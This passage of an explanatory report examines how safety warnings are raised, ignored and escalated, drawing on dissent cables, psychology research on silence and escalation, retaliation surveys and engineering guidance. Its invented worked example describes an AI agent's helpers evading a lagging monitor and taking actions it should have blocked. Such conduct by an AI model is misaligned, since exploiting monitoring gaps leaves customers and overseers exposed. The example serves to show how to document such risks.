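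The message that best fits the definition of a safety warning came from the embassy in Kabul, where 23 staff warned on 13 July 2021 that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged the State Department to speed up its evacuation plans. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the cable and replied. The day after the cable, the administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but this was too soon for the cable to have caused the decision. The Taliban took the city on 15 August, and the evacuation became a disaster. The staff were right about the danger, though even they seem to have expected more time than they got.

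In 2023 a House committee subpoenaed the cable. The department resisted, arguing that staff would stop writing candidly if Congress could read their dissents, but eventually let members see a redacted copy. The Congressional Research Service had raised the same question six years earlier. Keeping dissents secret protects the people who write them, but also a secretary who ignores them. The NRC avoids part of this problem by asking dissenters whether they want their files made public.

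In 2025 diplomats and aid officials used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, warning that ending its programmes would endanger US personnel and worsen humanitarian crises. The administration closed the agency anyway. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny of the cuts, but the magazine is published by the diplomats' own association, which also gave ten of the officers its William R. Rivkin Award. The channel still exists, at least on paper, and the January rules from the U.S. Department of State (2026) on what employees may say in public still exempt dissent messages from advance review.

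### Open letters from federal staff in 2025

Other federal employees dissented together and in public in the summer of 2025. In June, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, wrote to their director about cancelled grants and political interference. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) followed with their own letters. The FEMA letter came closest to a specific safety warning. Its signatories wrote that cuts and inexperienced leadership had left the country exposed to another disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,000 people in 2005.

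The EPA put 139 employees on leave within days of their letter of dissent, accused them of undermining the administration's agenda, and later dismissed several. FEMA suspended about 30 people the day after their letter. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, at first responded mildly and met some of the signatories, and NASA did not suspend its signatories as a group. Signing with hundreds of others did not guarantee protection. Agencies under the same president responded differently, which suggests that much depended on who ran each one.

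Managers have no duty to answer an open letter, as they do a DPO or a dissent cable, and the letter gives them a list of names. Many people signed anonymously for that reason, which protected them but made it harder for readers to judge what they knew. The letters also mixed warnings about particular dangers with objections to budgets and policy, so an agency head could dismiss the whole document as politics. NASA staff also objected to planned changes to the procedures themselves, specifically the system of technical authority that the agency had built after Columbia.

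## Experiments and surveys on speaking up and being heard

Inquiries and dissent files begin with somebody who spoke up, so they contain little about people who noticed a danger and kept quiet. Researchers also cannot rerun the Challenger teleconference with different managers to see whether they would have listened. They have tried to fill these gaps with experiments, often using students and invented companies, and with surveys that ask employees what happened when they raised a concern.

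### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser told participants in an experiment that another person due at the same session should ring home, where either good or bad news was waiting. Participants were more likely to pass on the whole message when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, short for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed the experiment to exclude the usual reasons for silence, so the messenger had no history with the recipient, had not caused the news and could expect no obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. An engineer reporting a bad test result to a manager may have all of those reasons to stay silent.

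The effect also appears when the messenger never meets the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if lost, and counted how many came back. People returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. If the same holds at work, people are more reluctant to pass on a warning when it is important.

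Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to deliver bad news. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), researchers timed one woman in each of 165 pairs as she gave the other good or bad news. Friends hesitated over bad news as much as strangers did, and the pattern fitted a wish to make a good impression. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports a different result from 309 people who broke news face to face, by text or by email. The channel made no difference, and the reluctance looked more like a private fear of upsetting the recipient. Managers can address the first motive by thanking people who bring bad news. The second is harder to remove, and judging by this result, letting staff send warnings by email would not remove it.

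People also share bad news more readily with third parties than with the person it concerns. A whole team may therefore know about a problem before its manager does.

These experiments measure hesitation over a single message, often between strangers, whereas a safety warning may take months of argument. Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, came closer to the workplace with an experiment on troubled software projects. They varied how much harm would follow if an employee failed to report the trouble, and looked separately at reporting inside and outside the organisation. Their results suggested that somewhat different considerations govern internal and external reporting.

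### Escalation of commitment

Managers who receive bad news about a project have often chosen that project themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested whether this affects later funding by having 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Some students chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, and the others were told that somebody else had chosen. They all then learned how both divisions had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had chosen a division that went on to fail gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the previously chosen division about $9 million. Staw called this escalating commitment, and researchers now use the term escalation of commitment for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible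 for it.

Later attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated only the condition in which students were responsible for a decision that had turned out badly, and found no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's money and others split the funds about evenly.

In Economics and Business Review (2021), Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers reported a clearer failure to replicate Staw's result. They translated his materials into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants put somewhat more money into divisions that were doing well, which accounted for about 1.6 per cent of the variation in their answers. Responsibility for the first choice accounted for practically none (p = 0.83). The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect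 a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two halves of their sample. But Staw's effect concerns only the people responsible for a bad choice, and with about 90 people in each group, the smallest difference they could reliably have detected was nearer 0.4 standard deviations. They also dropped a step in which Staw's students had justified their first choice in writing, which may matter because project directors have usually defended their projects many times.

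Experiments with real money give Staw more support. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. In the first of three experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), 51 people in Germany played 100 rounds of a poker-like game against a computer, in which they either paid a rising price to reveal each new card or dropped out. In half the rounds the computer had already made the early bets. At the same odds of losing, players were more likely to carry on when the early bets were their own. The later experiments repeated this result and also showed that players who had inherited a hand were more likely to make the opposite mistake of abandoning a good one. A project's founder may therefore ignore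 a sound warning that a newcomer might heed, though the newcomer may also cancel a sound project.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (June 2025) reported partial support for Staw from a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers fixed their plan before collecting data. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one failed and one mixed attempt, but not the 2025 one. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), pooled the earlier literature. According to the poker researchers' summary, it found that having preferred the original choice had a small effect, too small to explain away the effect of responsibility. Oddly, people who had made the first decision themselves escalated no more than people whom the experimenters had assigned to it. The responsibility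 effect is probably real in some settings, but it is too unreliable to predict how a particular manager will behave.

*Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) reports four experiments at the University of Göttingen. People responsible for a failing choice asked for critical information as readily as people who had not made the choice, but they judged the evidence for carrying on more favourably. This bias explained part of their extra spending. A director who asks for and reads every report may therefore still discount the critical ones in good faith.

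The timing of a warning may also matter. Schultze and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read comments on their choice before any bad results arrived. They thought up rebuttals to the critical comments and arguments supporting the favourable ones, which made them persist longer once losses began. An early warning could therefore backfire if it mainly gives the leader practice in refuting it. Information that clearly shows a project is failing reduces escalation of commitment, but a safety specialist rarely has such information before an accident.

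### Changing who decides

If people are biased by responsibility for their earlier choices, giving the next decision to someone else should help. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined a bank's commercial loans and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision maker both reduced escalation of commitment. This is better evidence than a role-play because real money and careers were at stake. But some bankers resisted marking a borrower as riskier when that would bring in outside scrutiny, and then committed more to the same borrower. NASA managers may have had a similar incentive when they kept foam loss and Starliner's thruster problems out of the serious categories.

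Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the same remedy in a working organisation and found only conditional support for it. Another suggestion is to hold managers accountable for how they decide instead of how things turn out. The one replication listed in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* did not reproduce the original result, even though its second experiment used a stronger form of accountability.

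This complicates the case for a single risk owner. Naming one person makes a decision traceable, but it also gives that person a past choice to defend at the next review. Mulloy waived his own launch constraint for six flights in a row, and refusing a seventh waiver would have meant admitting that the first was a mistake.

Managers may also have social reasons to persist with a failing course. In three experiments with 3,888 people, observers entrusted 29 per cent more money to decision makers who had done so. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that having once continued a failing project affects later persistence differently from having once stopped a promising one.

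### The deaf effect

Information systems researchers use the term "deaf effect" for a decision maker's failure to act on bad news that someone has delivered. Cuellar notes in *Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* that there is typically ample warning when a software project is failing, and that often a team member has tried to draw attention to the trouble.

Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson tested the causes of the deaf effect with a role-playing experiment in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006). Participants played a decision maker who hears bad news about a project and must choose whether to continue. Those who saw the message as relevant were willing to pull back. Whether they saw it as relevant depended chiefly on the reporter's credibility and gender. *The Deaf Effect Response to Whistle-Blowing* (2006), a workshop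 paper on a role-playing experiment, also found that credibility mattered, but its second factor was how much the message stood out.

Later studies added perceived risk as a factor. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, found that managers tend to treat a warning as irrelevant when they doubt the reporter and think the project unlikely to fail. The reporter's role, an illusion of control over events and a highly political workplace also made this "deaf effect", in which managers ignore bad news, more common. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, found that men perceived less risk than women and were more willing to take it, so they were more likely to ignore the report.

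Credibility is a recurring factor in these experiments, but largely the same small group of researchers ran them, and in a role-play a paragraph of background establishes a person's credibility. At work, that credibility changes, partly because of the warnings themselves. Someone who objects often can become the in-house doubter Hirschman described, and then people take each new warning less seriously.

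Giving less weight to a warning from someone whose judgement is in doubt is reasonable up to a point. In the earlier example, the director put the chance of an accident at 0.5 per cent, and a delay was worthwhile above 0.8 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a warning should raise the director's estimate above 0.8 per cent if the person giving it is at least 1.6 times as likely to raise the alarm when an accident is coming as when it is not. Most engineers who work on the part ought to meet that standard. A director who hears one of them and changes nothing is going beyond doubt and treating the warning as almost worthless.

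### Challenging and supportive suggestions

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, studied how speaking up affects a manager's opinion of the speaker. He separated challenging suggestions, which aim to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive ones, which defend them. According to the Institute for PR's *Upward Communication*, his field study collected data from store managers at 281 restaurants and from those managers' supervisors. People who challenged more got worse performance ratings, and their superiors endorsed their ideas less.

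The restaurant data alone cannot show which came first, because weak performers may have more to complain about. Burris therefore added two experiments, which gave the same result. He traced it to superiors seeing challengers as less loyal and more threatening. Hirschman, by contrast, thought loyalty kept people arguing when they could leave.

A request to delay a launch is nearly always challenging in this sense. It is also what MacMillan (2020), following earlier researchers, calls prohibitive voice, which aims to stop harm to the organisation, whereas promotive voice points to opportunities. Charlice Hurst, one of the researchers, said in the University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* that employees close to their leaders did not raise more challenging concerns, and leaders did not receive them better, although her team had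 expected both.

Managers may also miss that anyone has spoken. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, Burris, James Detert and Alexander Romney compared employees' and managers' views of how much the employees spoke up. Employees whose own estimate was higher than their manager's got worse performance ratings and were more likely to lose their jobs. One possible explanation is that employees count hints and asides as warnings when their managers don't. Putting a warning in writing and asking for a decision leaves less room for that misunderstanding.

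Suggestions could meet more or less resistance in restaurants than in rocket programmes. A store manager's suggestion may be a matter of taste, which makes it easy to mark down, whereas an engineer can bring data. But the engineer is asking for something far more expensive.

### Why employees keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important, and only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up. According to Psych Safety's *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, the issue employees most often kept quiet about, at 37.5 per cent, was a concern about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor. A safety warning often implies such a concern even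 when the author doesn't state it, since "the joint is failing" raises the question of who approved the joint.

NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015) lists the reasons people gave most often for staying silent. The two most common were fear of being seen in a bad light and fear of damaging relationships, and the third was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. That belief matters particularly for deprioritised warnings. An employee who watches leaders thank a colleague for a warning and then keep the launch date learns, accurately, that warnings may not change decisions there, even though nobody was threatened.

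Forty interviews with people in fields such as consulting, financial services and advertising cannot show how common silence is in a chemical plant or an AI laboratory. Keeping silent "at least once" is also a low threshold, which most people with a few years' experience would probably meet. Morrison later worked with Kelly See and Caitlin Pan on a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* reports that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence and that managers' openness reduced it. The healthcare survey is the closest of the three to safety work, because a patient can be hurt when a nurse doesn't voice a concern. Such surveys still rely on people's own accounts of their silence, and someone who kept quiet out of indifference may prefer to remember feeling powerless.

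### How often people who report suffer for it

The US National Business Ethics Survey of 2011 asked employees directly. According to the CFA Institute, 45 per cent had observed wrongdoing and 65 per cent of those had reported it. Of those who reported, 22 per cent said they had experienced retaliation, up from about 15 per cent in 2009. Among the people who saw wrongdoing and stayed quiet, 46 per cent gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Out of 1,000 workers, that makes about 64 who said they had suffered for reporting and about 72 who had kept quiet at least partly out of fear. The fear silenced slightly more people than the retaliation hurt. (At Boeing, 29 per cent of certification staff had the same kind of worry in 2016.)

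Later surveys by the same organisation, now the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, gave far higher figures for the United States: 44 per cent in 2017 and 79 per cent in 2020. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in nine years, so changes in the questions or in the people answering them probably account for part of the rise. No single figure is a very reliable estimate of the general rate of retaliation. The surveys also measure what employees perceived, and a missed promotion may have been unrelated to a report.

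In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who had exposed each reported fraud at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. In an early version of the study, employees exposed 19 per cent of the cases, industry regulators 16 per cent and the media 14 per cent. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes that version as finding that, in 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee alleged dismissal, resignation under duress or a significant change in responsibilities.

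The 82 per cent figure covers only people publicly named in frauds large enough to make the news, and it is based on what they alleged, though it is often repeated as the risk of speaking up. It would not include an employee who told the finance director about a false invoice and saw it corrected. The 22 per cent from 2011 includes many such minor cases, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Someone who takes a warning to a regulator or a newspaper is probably closer to the 82 per cent group, although that group excludes anonymous sources.

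Financial rewards can offset some of the income that whistleblowers lose. The False Claims Act lets insiders sue companies that cheat the US government and keep part of what the government recovers. Court filings and career records for up to 1,168 people who used it suggest that their long-term income fell by about 8.6 per cent, or $6,500 a year, and that they could expect an award of about $140,000. Ignoring interest, that would cover about 21 years of lost income. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards influenced who detected fraud against the government, without bringing more frivolous suits. People whose safety warnings recover no public money usually receive no comparable reward.

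Fraud is also an imperfect stand-in for danger. Investigators can prove fraud from documents, which vindicates the whistleblower. But a safety specialist warns about something that may never happen, so the employer can keep calling the warning mistaken for years. That could make retaliation easier to justify or less necessary, and the fraud data cannot show which.

### Hotline reports and lawsuits

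*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) compares how heavily employees used their firm's internal reporting system with the firm's later legal trouble. It uses a hotline provider's records of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. According to *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, an article hosted by the hotline company NAVEX, a one standard deviation increase in use was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 per cent lower settlements over three years.

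One standard deviation is a large difference, roughly that between an average firm and one whose hotline is busier than those of five-sixths of firms. For a firm that would otherwise face 20 lawsuits in three years, a 6.9 per cent reduction means one or two fewer. The drop in settlements is more impressive, and would be consistent with managers dealing with problems while they were still small.

Stubben and Welch (2018) argue in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that a high number of reports about theft, harassment or manipulated accounts does not necessarily mean a firm has more trouble, because it may reflect management's effort to find trouble early. Many executives had told the researchers that their goal was zero reports, which a firm can achieve by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

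The link between hotline reports and lawsuits may not be causal. Firms with busy hotlines are typically older and more profitable, according to the NAVEX article, and managers who encourage reports probably do many other things well. The data came from a company that sells hotlines, which is a reason for caution, though the study appeared in a leading accounting journal. The study also measured lawsuits, not accidents. Acting on a report of harassment or theft costs little compared with grounding a fleet, so an executive can welcome hundreds of such reports a year and still overrule a safety warning that threatens a launch.

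Speaking up hurt individuals in Burris's restaurants but went with better results for the organisation in these firms. Both findings can be true because the person who gives a warning is the one harmed, through a lower rating or a lost promotion, while shareholders keep the savings from an avoided lawsuit. A hotline may help by letting people report without their manager knowing who did it.

### Credibility, responsibility and volume

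Research only partly supports the common advice to would-be dissenters that who gives a warning, and to whom, matters more than how often it is given. The deaf effect experiments support choosing a credible messenger, and the work on escalation gives weaker support to finding a listener who did not choose the project. But none of these studies directly compared either factor with repeating the warning.

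Two engineers who independently reach the same view give a director more evidence than either could alone, whereas repeat copies of one engineer's memo add none. In the example of the 0.5 per cent director, suppose each engineer is 1.3 times as likely to raise the alarm when an accident is coming as when one is not. Neither warning alone would justify the delay, but together the two ratios multiply to about 1.7, above the 1.6 needed. Ten signatures on a letter that one person drafted do not combine in this way unless the signatories checked the danger for themselves.

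The inquiries give less support than the role-plays to the idea that credibility gets a warning acted on. Boisjoly was Thiokol's specialist on the seal, Clarke ran counterterrorism for two presidents and Lochridge was OceanGate's own director of marine operations. Their leaders had good reason to think them competent but still put something else first. This may again be a selection effect, since credible warnings that worked led to no inquiry. Another possible explanation is that credibility mostly affects whether a manager believes a danger exists. If so, once a manager believes it, a more trusted messenger adds little, and the outcome depends on the consequences of delay and who would bear them.

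## How to document a warning and escalate it

A person raising a warning seldom knows at first whether the leader reading it doubts the danger or accepts it but puts the launch date first. The first kind of leader needs evidence, and the second needs to face a decision that other people can see. A careful written warning can provide the evidence and make the decision visible. Engineering societies, hospitals and whistleblower groups have published advice on how to raise and escalate warnings. Most of it grew out of particular disputes, and researchers do not seem to have compared people who followed it with people who did not. Parts of it can still be checked against the inquiries, dissent records and experiments.

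### The IEEE guidelines

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) took up the issue of dissent because of a case at Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the railway around San Francisco. Around 1972, three IEEE members working on the railway found unsafe practices. Stephen Unger, a computer scientist who later chaired IEEE's ethics committee, recounts that their managers repeatedly dismissed their concerns, so they went to BART's board. The board also rejected their concerns, and BART soon fired all three. Later investigations confirmed what they had said. IEEE filed a brief supporting their lawsuit, which BART settled out of court.

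The committee put its *Guidelines for Engineers Dissenting on Ethical Grounds* online in November 1996, as Farber (1996) reported in *IEEE Guidelines to Resolve Ethical Conflicts on Web*. The teaching site Computing Cases discusses six of the recommendations in *Ethical Dissent*, using the case of Margaret Goodearl, who objected to shortcuts in chip testing at Hughes Aircraft. In brief, they are:

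1. Establish a clear technical foundation.
2. Keep the argument professional, impersonal and free of side issues.
3. Catch problems early and argue at the lowest possible level of management.
4. Make sure the issue is important enough before taking a big personal risk over it.
5. Use the organisation's procedures for settling disputes, and help to create them.
6. Keep records.

Challenger supports doing the technical work early, because an hour before the teleconference was too late to start tabulating O-ring damage.

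It is hard to keep the argument impersonal, because a warning about a joint also reflects on whoever approved it. People at Hughes came to see Goodearl as a "disgruntled employee", and according to Computing Cases this hurt her at work and later in court. One way around this is to write about what has changed since the approval, such as a new test result, so that a manager can reverse the decision without admitting a mistake.

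The evidence on raising problems early is mixed. Computing Cases points out that a company finds it hard to back away from a product that is late or has a public delivery date. But one of the escalation experiments suggested that early criticism can give a leader practice in refuting it. An early warning that asks only for a test may avoid this because it gives the leader less to argue with.

Keeping a warning at the lowest possible level has the weakest support. Marshall's managers kept Thiokol's objection at their own level, and the officials who could have stopped the countdown never heard it. A warning can start low, but its author should decide at the outset when to escalate it.

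Employees also need to know how a dispute procedure works before they use it. Goodearl complained to the personnel department, and her contact there reported it straight to her supervisor.

An engineer should not count on a professional society for help, as IEEE did not keep up its own support for dissenters. Its ethics hotline opened in August 1996 and closed a year later, after its lawyers warned of possible lawsuits. Unger had found that the American accountants' institute answered more than 7,000 ethics calls a year without being sued. Elden (2015), in *An Input to the Task Force To Restore IEEE Ethics Advice*, adds that in 2005 the board barred the ethics committee from disputes between employees and employers. He also notes that in the three major cases IEEE had backed, the employer had fired the engineer before help arrived. Unger and Elden were both campaigning to restore the support,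 but Open Textbooks for Hong Kong also records that IEEE removed the dissent material from its website.

Professional codes require engineers to speak up. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says that an engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". NSPE's ethics board applies the code to invented or anonymised cases. In *Silent Dissent*, an engineer suspects that a manager has handed over another company's fuel tank drawings to copy. The engineer pretends to work on them, then leaves for another job. The board ruled that the engineer should have raised the concern at once and documented the reasons for refusing. It also cited an earlier case in which it had censured an engineer for reporting an employer too hastily.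 The code does not specify when an overruled engineer should go outside the organisation.

### Saying it aloud first

Most warnings begin with a conversation, and people often phrase them so gently that the listener misses them. Airlines and hospitals have tried to fix this with graded challenge, a set of phrases that grow firmer each time the listener fails to respond.

The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) lists two scripts for raising a concern. CUS stands for "I am Concerned, I am Uncomfortable, this might be a Safety issue". ARCC tells staff to ask a question, request a change, state a concern and then use the chain of command. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* explains a third, PACE, which runs from probing to alerting, challenging and emergency action. Under the two-challenge rule, which human factors specialists developed for airline crews,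 someone whose first objection gets no adequate answer voices it at least twice and then goes to a supervisor. *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, a training page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, adds that the challenger must tell the whole team that they are escalating the concern, and that the person challenged must acknowledge it.

The lack of an escalation procedure can have serious consequences. When a First Air jet hit a hill near Resolute Bay in Arctic Canada in 2011, the airline had given first officers no guidance on how to go from voicing a concern to aborting a landing or taking the controls.

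Hospital research supports stating concerns explicitly. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* reports that oncology staff often used questions, gestures and other signals to point out a colleague's mistake, and that these did not always work. It also cites an experiment in which trainee anaesthetists who had learned the two-challenge rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively. This was in simulated operations, where no careers were at stake. A literature review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which training improved behaviour and three that showed only that more people felt able to speak up afterwards.

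These scripts suit a danger that is minutes away and a listener who has made a slip. A third reminder will add little when a product director has considered the warning and deliberately chosen to keep the launch date. It still helps to state the concern plainly, repeat it if necessary, and then escalate it in front of the team.

The Online Ethics Center (2021) suggests talking to a supervisor once more before going over their head, beginning with "I'd really like to understand more about why you and I disagree." The answer is useful whether the supervisor gives a technical reason that the engineer had not considered or cites the launch date.

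It is unwise to stop after a conversation, though. In another NSPE board case, an engineer spoke to a town supervisor, who agreed to look into the matter, but nothing happened. An oral promise leaves the engineer unsure whether anyone has made a decision.

### What the memo contains

If talking does not settle the matter, the next step is a short memo, preferably a single page with the data attached. It needs seven things:

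1. The danger and its mechanism, step by step. A sceptic could test Thiokol's account of the cold O-ring on a bench.
2. The evidence, including whatever points the other way. The undamaged flights missing from Thiokol's charts would have strengthened its case.
3. The writer's confidence, as a number or a range, with a note of which parts are guesses.
4. What would change the writer's mind. This keeps the writer honest and makes it reasonable to ask the reader the same question.
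5. The action the writer wants, its cost, and any cheaper alternative. Boisjoly asked for a full-time team and not for a halt to flights, and the flights continued.
6. A deadline tied to a particular decision, such as a release review on Friday. Without one, a warning can lapse as the Marines' request for mine-resistant vehicles did.
7. The name of the risk owner. Part of the trouble with the same request was that one office was waiting for another.

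Hospitals teach staff a structure for raising concerns aloud. AHRQ's *Overview of Mutual Support Key Concepts and Tools* divides the assertive statement into an opening, the concern, the problem, a solution and agreement on next steps. A memo may have to persuade someone who has never met its author, so it also needs to state how confident the author is and what test would disprove the warning.

A memo should cover one danger. If it also complains about budgets, as the federal open letters of 2025 did, it is easier to dismiss as politics. For the same reason, it should leave out who approved the design, how often the author has been right before and what is wrong with the company.

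### Asking somebody to accept the risk in writing

A request to sign a risk acceptance is harder for a manager to ignore than a memo, which can go unanswered without anyone noticing. The person raising the warning drafts a few sentences stating the danger, the decision to go ahead and the date the acceptance expires, and leaves the risk owner to fill in the reason for the decision. NASA requires one named person to justify accepting a safety risk, and employees elsewhere can ask for the same thing even if no rule requires it.

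Any reply to the memo is useful. A signature shows that someone has made a decision, and a more senior reader can see if the reason for it is weak. A manager who answers "I can't sign that" may lack the authority, in which case the memo has gone to the wrong person. If the manager has the authority and still refuses, the employee can escalate the refusal, which is easier than escalating a lack of response.

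There is less reason to expect a signature to improve the manager's judgement. Marshall's formal waivers did not stop the shuttle flying with a faulty joint, and the evidence that accountability improves decisions is weak. If a company's managers sign fifty acceptances a year, they will soon sign them without reading. A manager who has signed also has a decision to defend at the next review.

People responsible for a decision tend to interpret later evidence in its favour. Agreeing in advance on what evidence would reopen the question partly corrects for this. A limit alone is not enough, though, because Thiokol had one for O-ring erosion, and Mulloy kept waiving the launch constraint after a ring exceeded it.

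A useful sign is defined by a number and should be a near miss, because waiting for an accident would be too late. Somebody outside the project should watch for it. The agreed response should happen automatically unless a more senior person cancels it, so that carrying on requires a new decision. In return, the author can promise to withdraw the warning if the sign has not appeared by a certain date.

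### A worked example

An invented AI developer plans to release a new agent on Tuesday 10 March. The agent does tasks for business customers using their passwords, while a second program, the monitor, reads its actions and can stop them. An engineer on the monitoring team discovers a gap. When the agent hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper's actions reach the monitor hours late. The engineer mentions this to the head of product, who says it sounds worth fixing at some point. The engineer then writes this memo:

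> To: the head of product, as risk owner for the release
> Monday 2 March
>
> I recommend moving the release from 10 to 20 March so that we can close a monitoring gap, and I need your decision by noon on Thursday because the release review meets on Friday. When the agent starts a helper, the helper's actions reach the monitor up to six hours late. A helper with a customer's password could delete or send out data, and we would find out afterwards. We ran 400 tests designed to tempt the agent, and in six of them a helper did something the monitor should have blocked but didn't. We have seen no such behaviour in three months of staff use. I put the chance of a serious incident in the first year at 3 per cent if we leave the gap and 1 per cent if we close it. Both figures are judgements, and the first could be anywhere from 1 to 6. The security team thinks an incident would cost about $2 billion,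 and finance thinks the delay would cost $20 million. On those figures, closing the gap avoids $40 million in incident costs on average, and it pays for itself if it cuts the risk by more than 1 percentage point. I would withdraw this recommendation if the security team spent two days trying to do damage through a helper and failed. If 10 days is too long, we could release on time with helpers switched off, though nobody has estimated what that would cost.

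On Wednesday the head of product answers: "Thanks, this is really useful. We're committed to the 10th, so let's put it at the top of the list for April." The head of product has deprioritised the warning without disputing any of the figures.

The engineer's second step is to reply the same day, asking which estimate looks wrong and attaching a draft acceptance:

> We are releasing on 10 March knowing that helpers' actions can reach the monitor six hours late. I accept this risk until 10 April because ______. If the late records show that the monitor should have blocked two actions in any week, we will switch helpers off until we have fixed the delay.

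The head of product now has to fill in the blank, and gives a more substantial answer, that 3 per cent looks too high and 1.2 per cent is closer. If closing the gap still removed two-thirds of the risk, it would cut the chance by 0.8 percentage points and reduce the expected loss by $16 million, which is less than the delay would cost. The head of product will not sign, because the company has no such form. But the two now disagree about a number, and a test could narrow their disagreement.

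In the third step, the engineer tells the head of product that they are taking the question to the chief security officer, who does not answer to the product division. The engineer and the head of product write down where they agree and differ, as NASA asks the two sides of a formal dissent to do. The engineer now makes a smaller request, for two days of testing before the launch and an estimate of what it would cost to release without helpers.

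Over the weekend the testers manage to delete a dummy customer's files through a helper. Finance estimates that switching helpers off for 10 days would cost $6 million. The company releases on 10 March with helpers switched off and turns them on once it has closed the gap.

This example is invented, and the chief security officer might instead have backed the head of product. The engineer would then have had to choose between supporting the decision, lodging a formal dissent and approaching the board. The engineer's request for a signed acceptance that included the two-actions-a-week sign would still have been worth pressing.

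Both probabilities in the memo are guesses, but the recommendation would hold even if they were off by a fair amount. If the true figures were 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, the delay would exactly pay for itself. Who would bear the $2 billion loss matters more. If customers and bystanders bore more than half of it, the delay would cost the company more than the company saved, though it would still be worthwhile for everyone taken together. The average loss also understates the danger of ruin, because a company that could not survive a $2 billion loss should pay more than $40 million to avoid a 2 per cent chance of one.

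The $20 million is uncertain too. Some of it may be sales that arrive 10 days late, but a customer who signs with a competitor in the meantime may never come back. The head of product probably knows more about that than the engineer does. The delay would prevent an incident in only 2 releases out of 100, so in the other 98 the company would pay $20 million without preventing one.

### Allies, skipped levels and anonymous reports

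The most useful ally is a second specialist who checks the danger independently. The engineer in the example could have asked a colleague to estimate the chance of an incident without seeing any figure first, then put both estimates in the memo. Acting together helps too. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025) that Boeing could dismiss whistleblowers one at a time because they did not know about each other and so could not show a pattern.

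Who presents the warning also matters. *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*, a study of hospital staff, found that a speaker's seniority and discipline affected how colleagues took a warning. This is a reason to ask a senior ally to deliver it, or at least to be in the room. An outside body can also help. Unger (1999) wrote in *IEEE Engineering Ethics Cases* that an employer finds it much harder to brush off an engineer when a large organisation takes an interest in the case.

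Staff sometimes worry that acting together is disloyal. The NSPE ethics board considered a group of employees filing a grievance and thought it "would be going too far" to say that engineers may never file one together.

Skipping a level makes sense when the manager is part of the problem, refuses to pass the warning on, or will not answer before the decision. The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing for engineers and technicians* (2025), from the body that regulates the profession in the UK, advises people whose manager is part of the cause to get advice on how to escalate. It is usually wise to tell the manager before skipping a level, as Boisjoly did, because otherwise people can argue about how the warning was raised instead of the warning itself. Going to managers first does not give much protection, however, since the BART engineers had tried theirs repeatedly before they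 went to the board and still lost their jobs.

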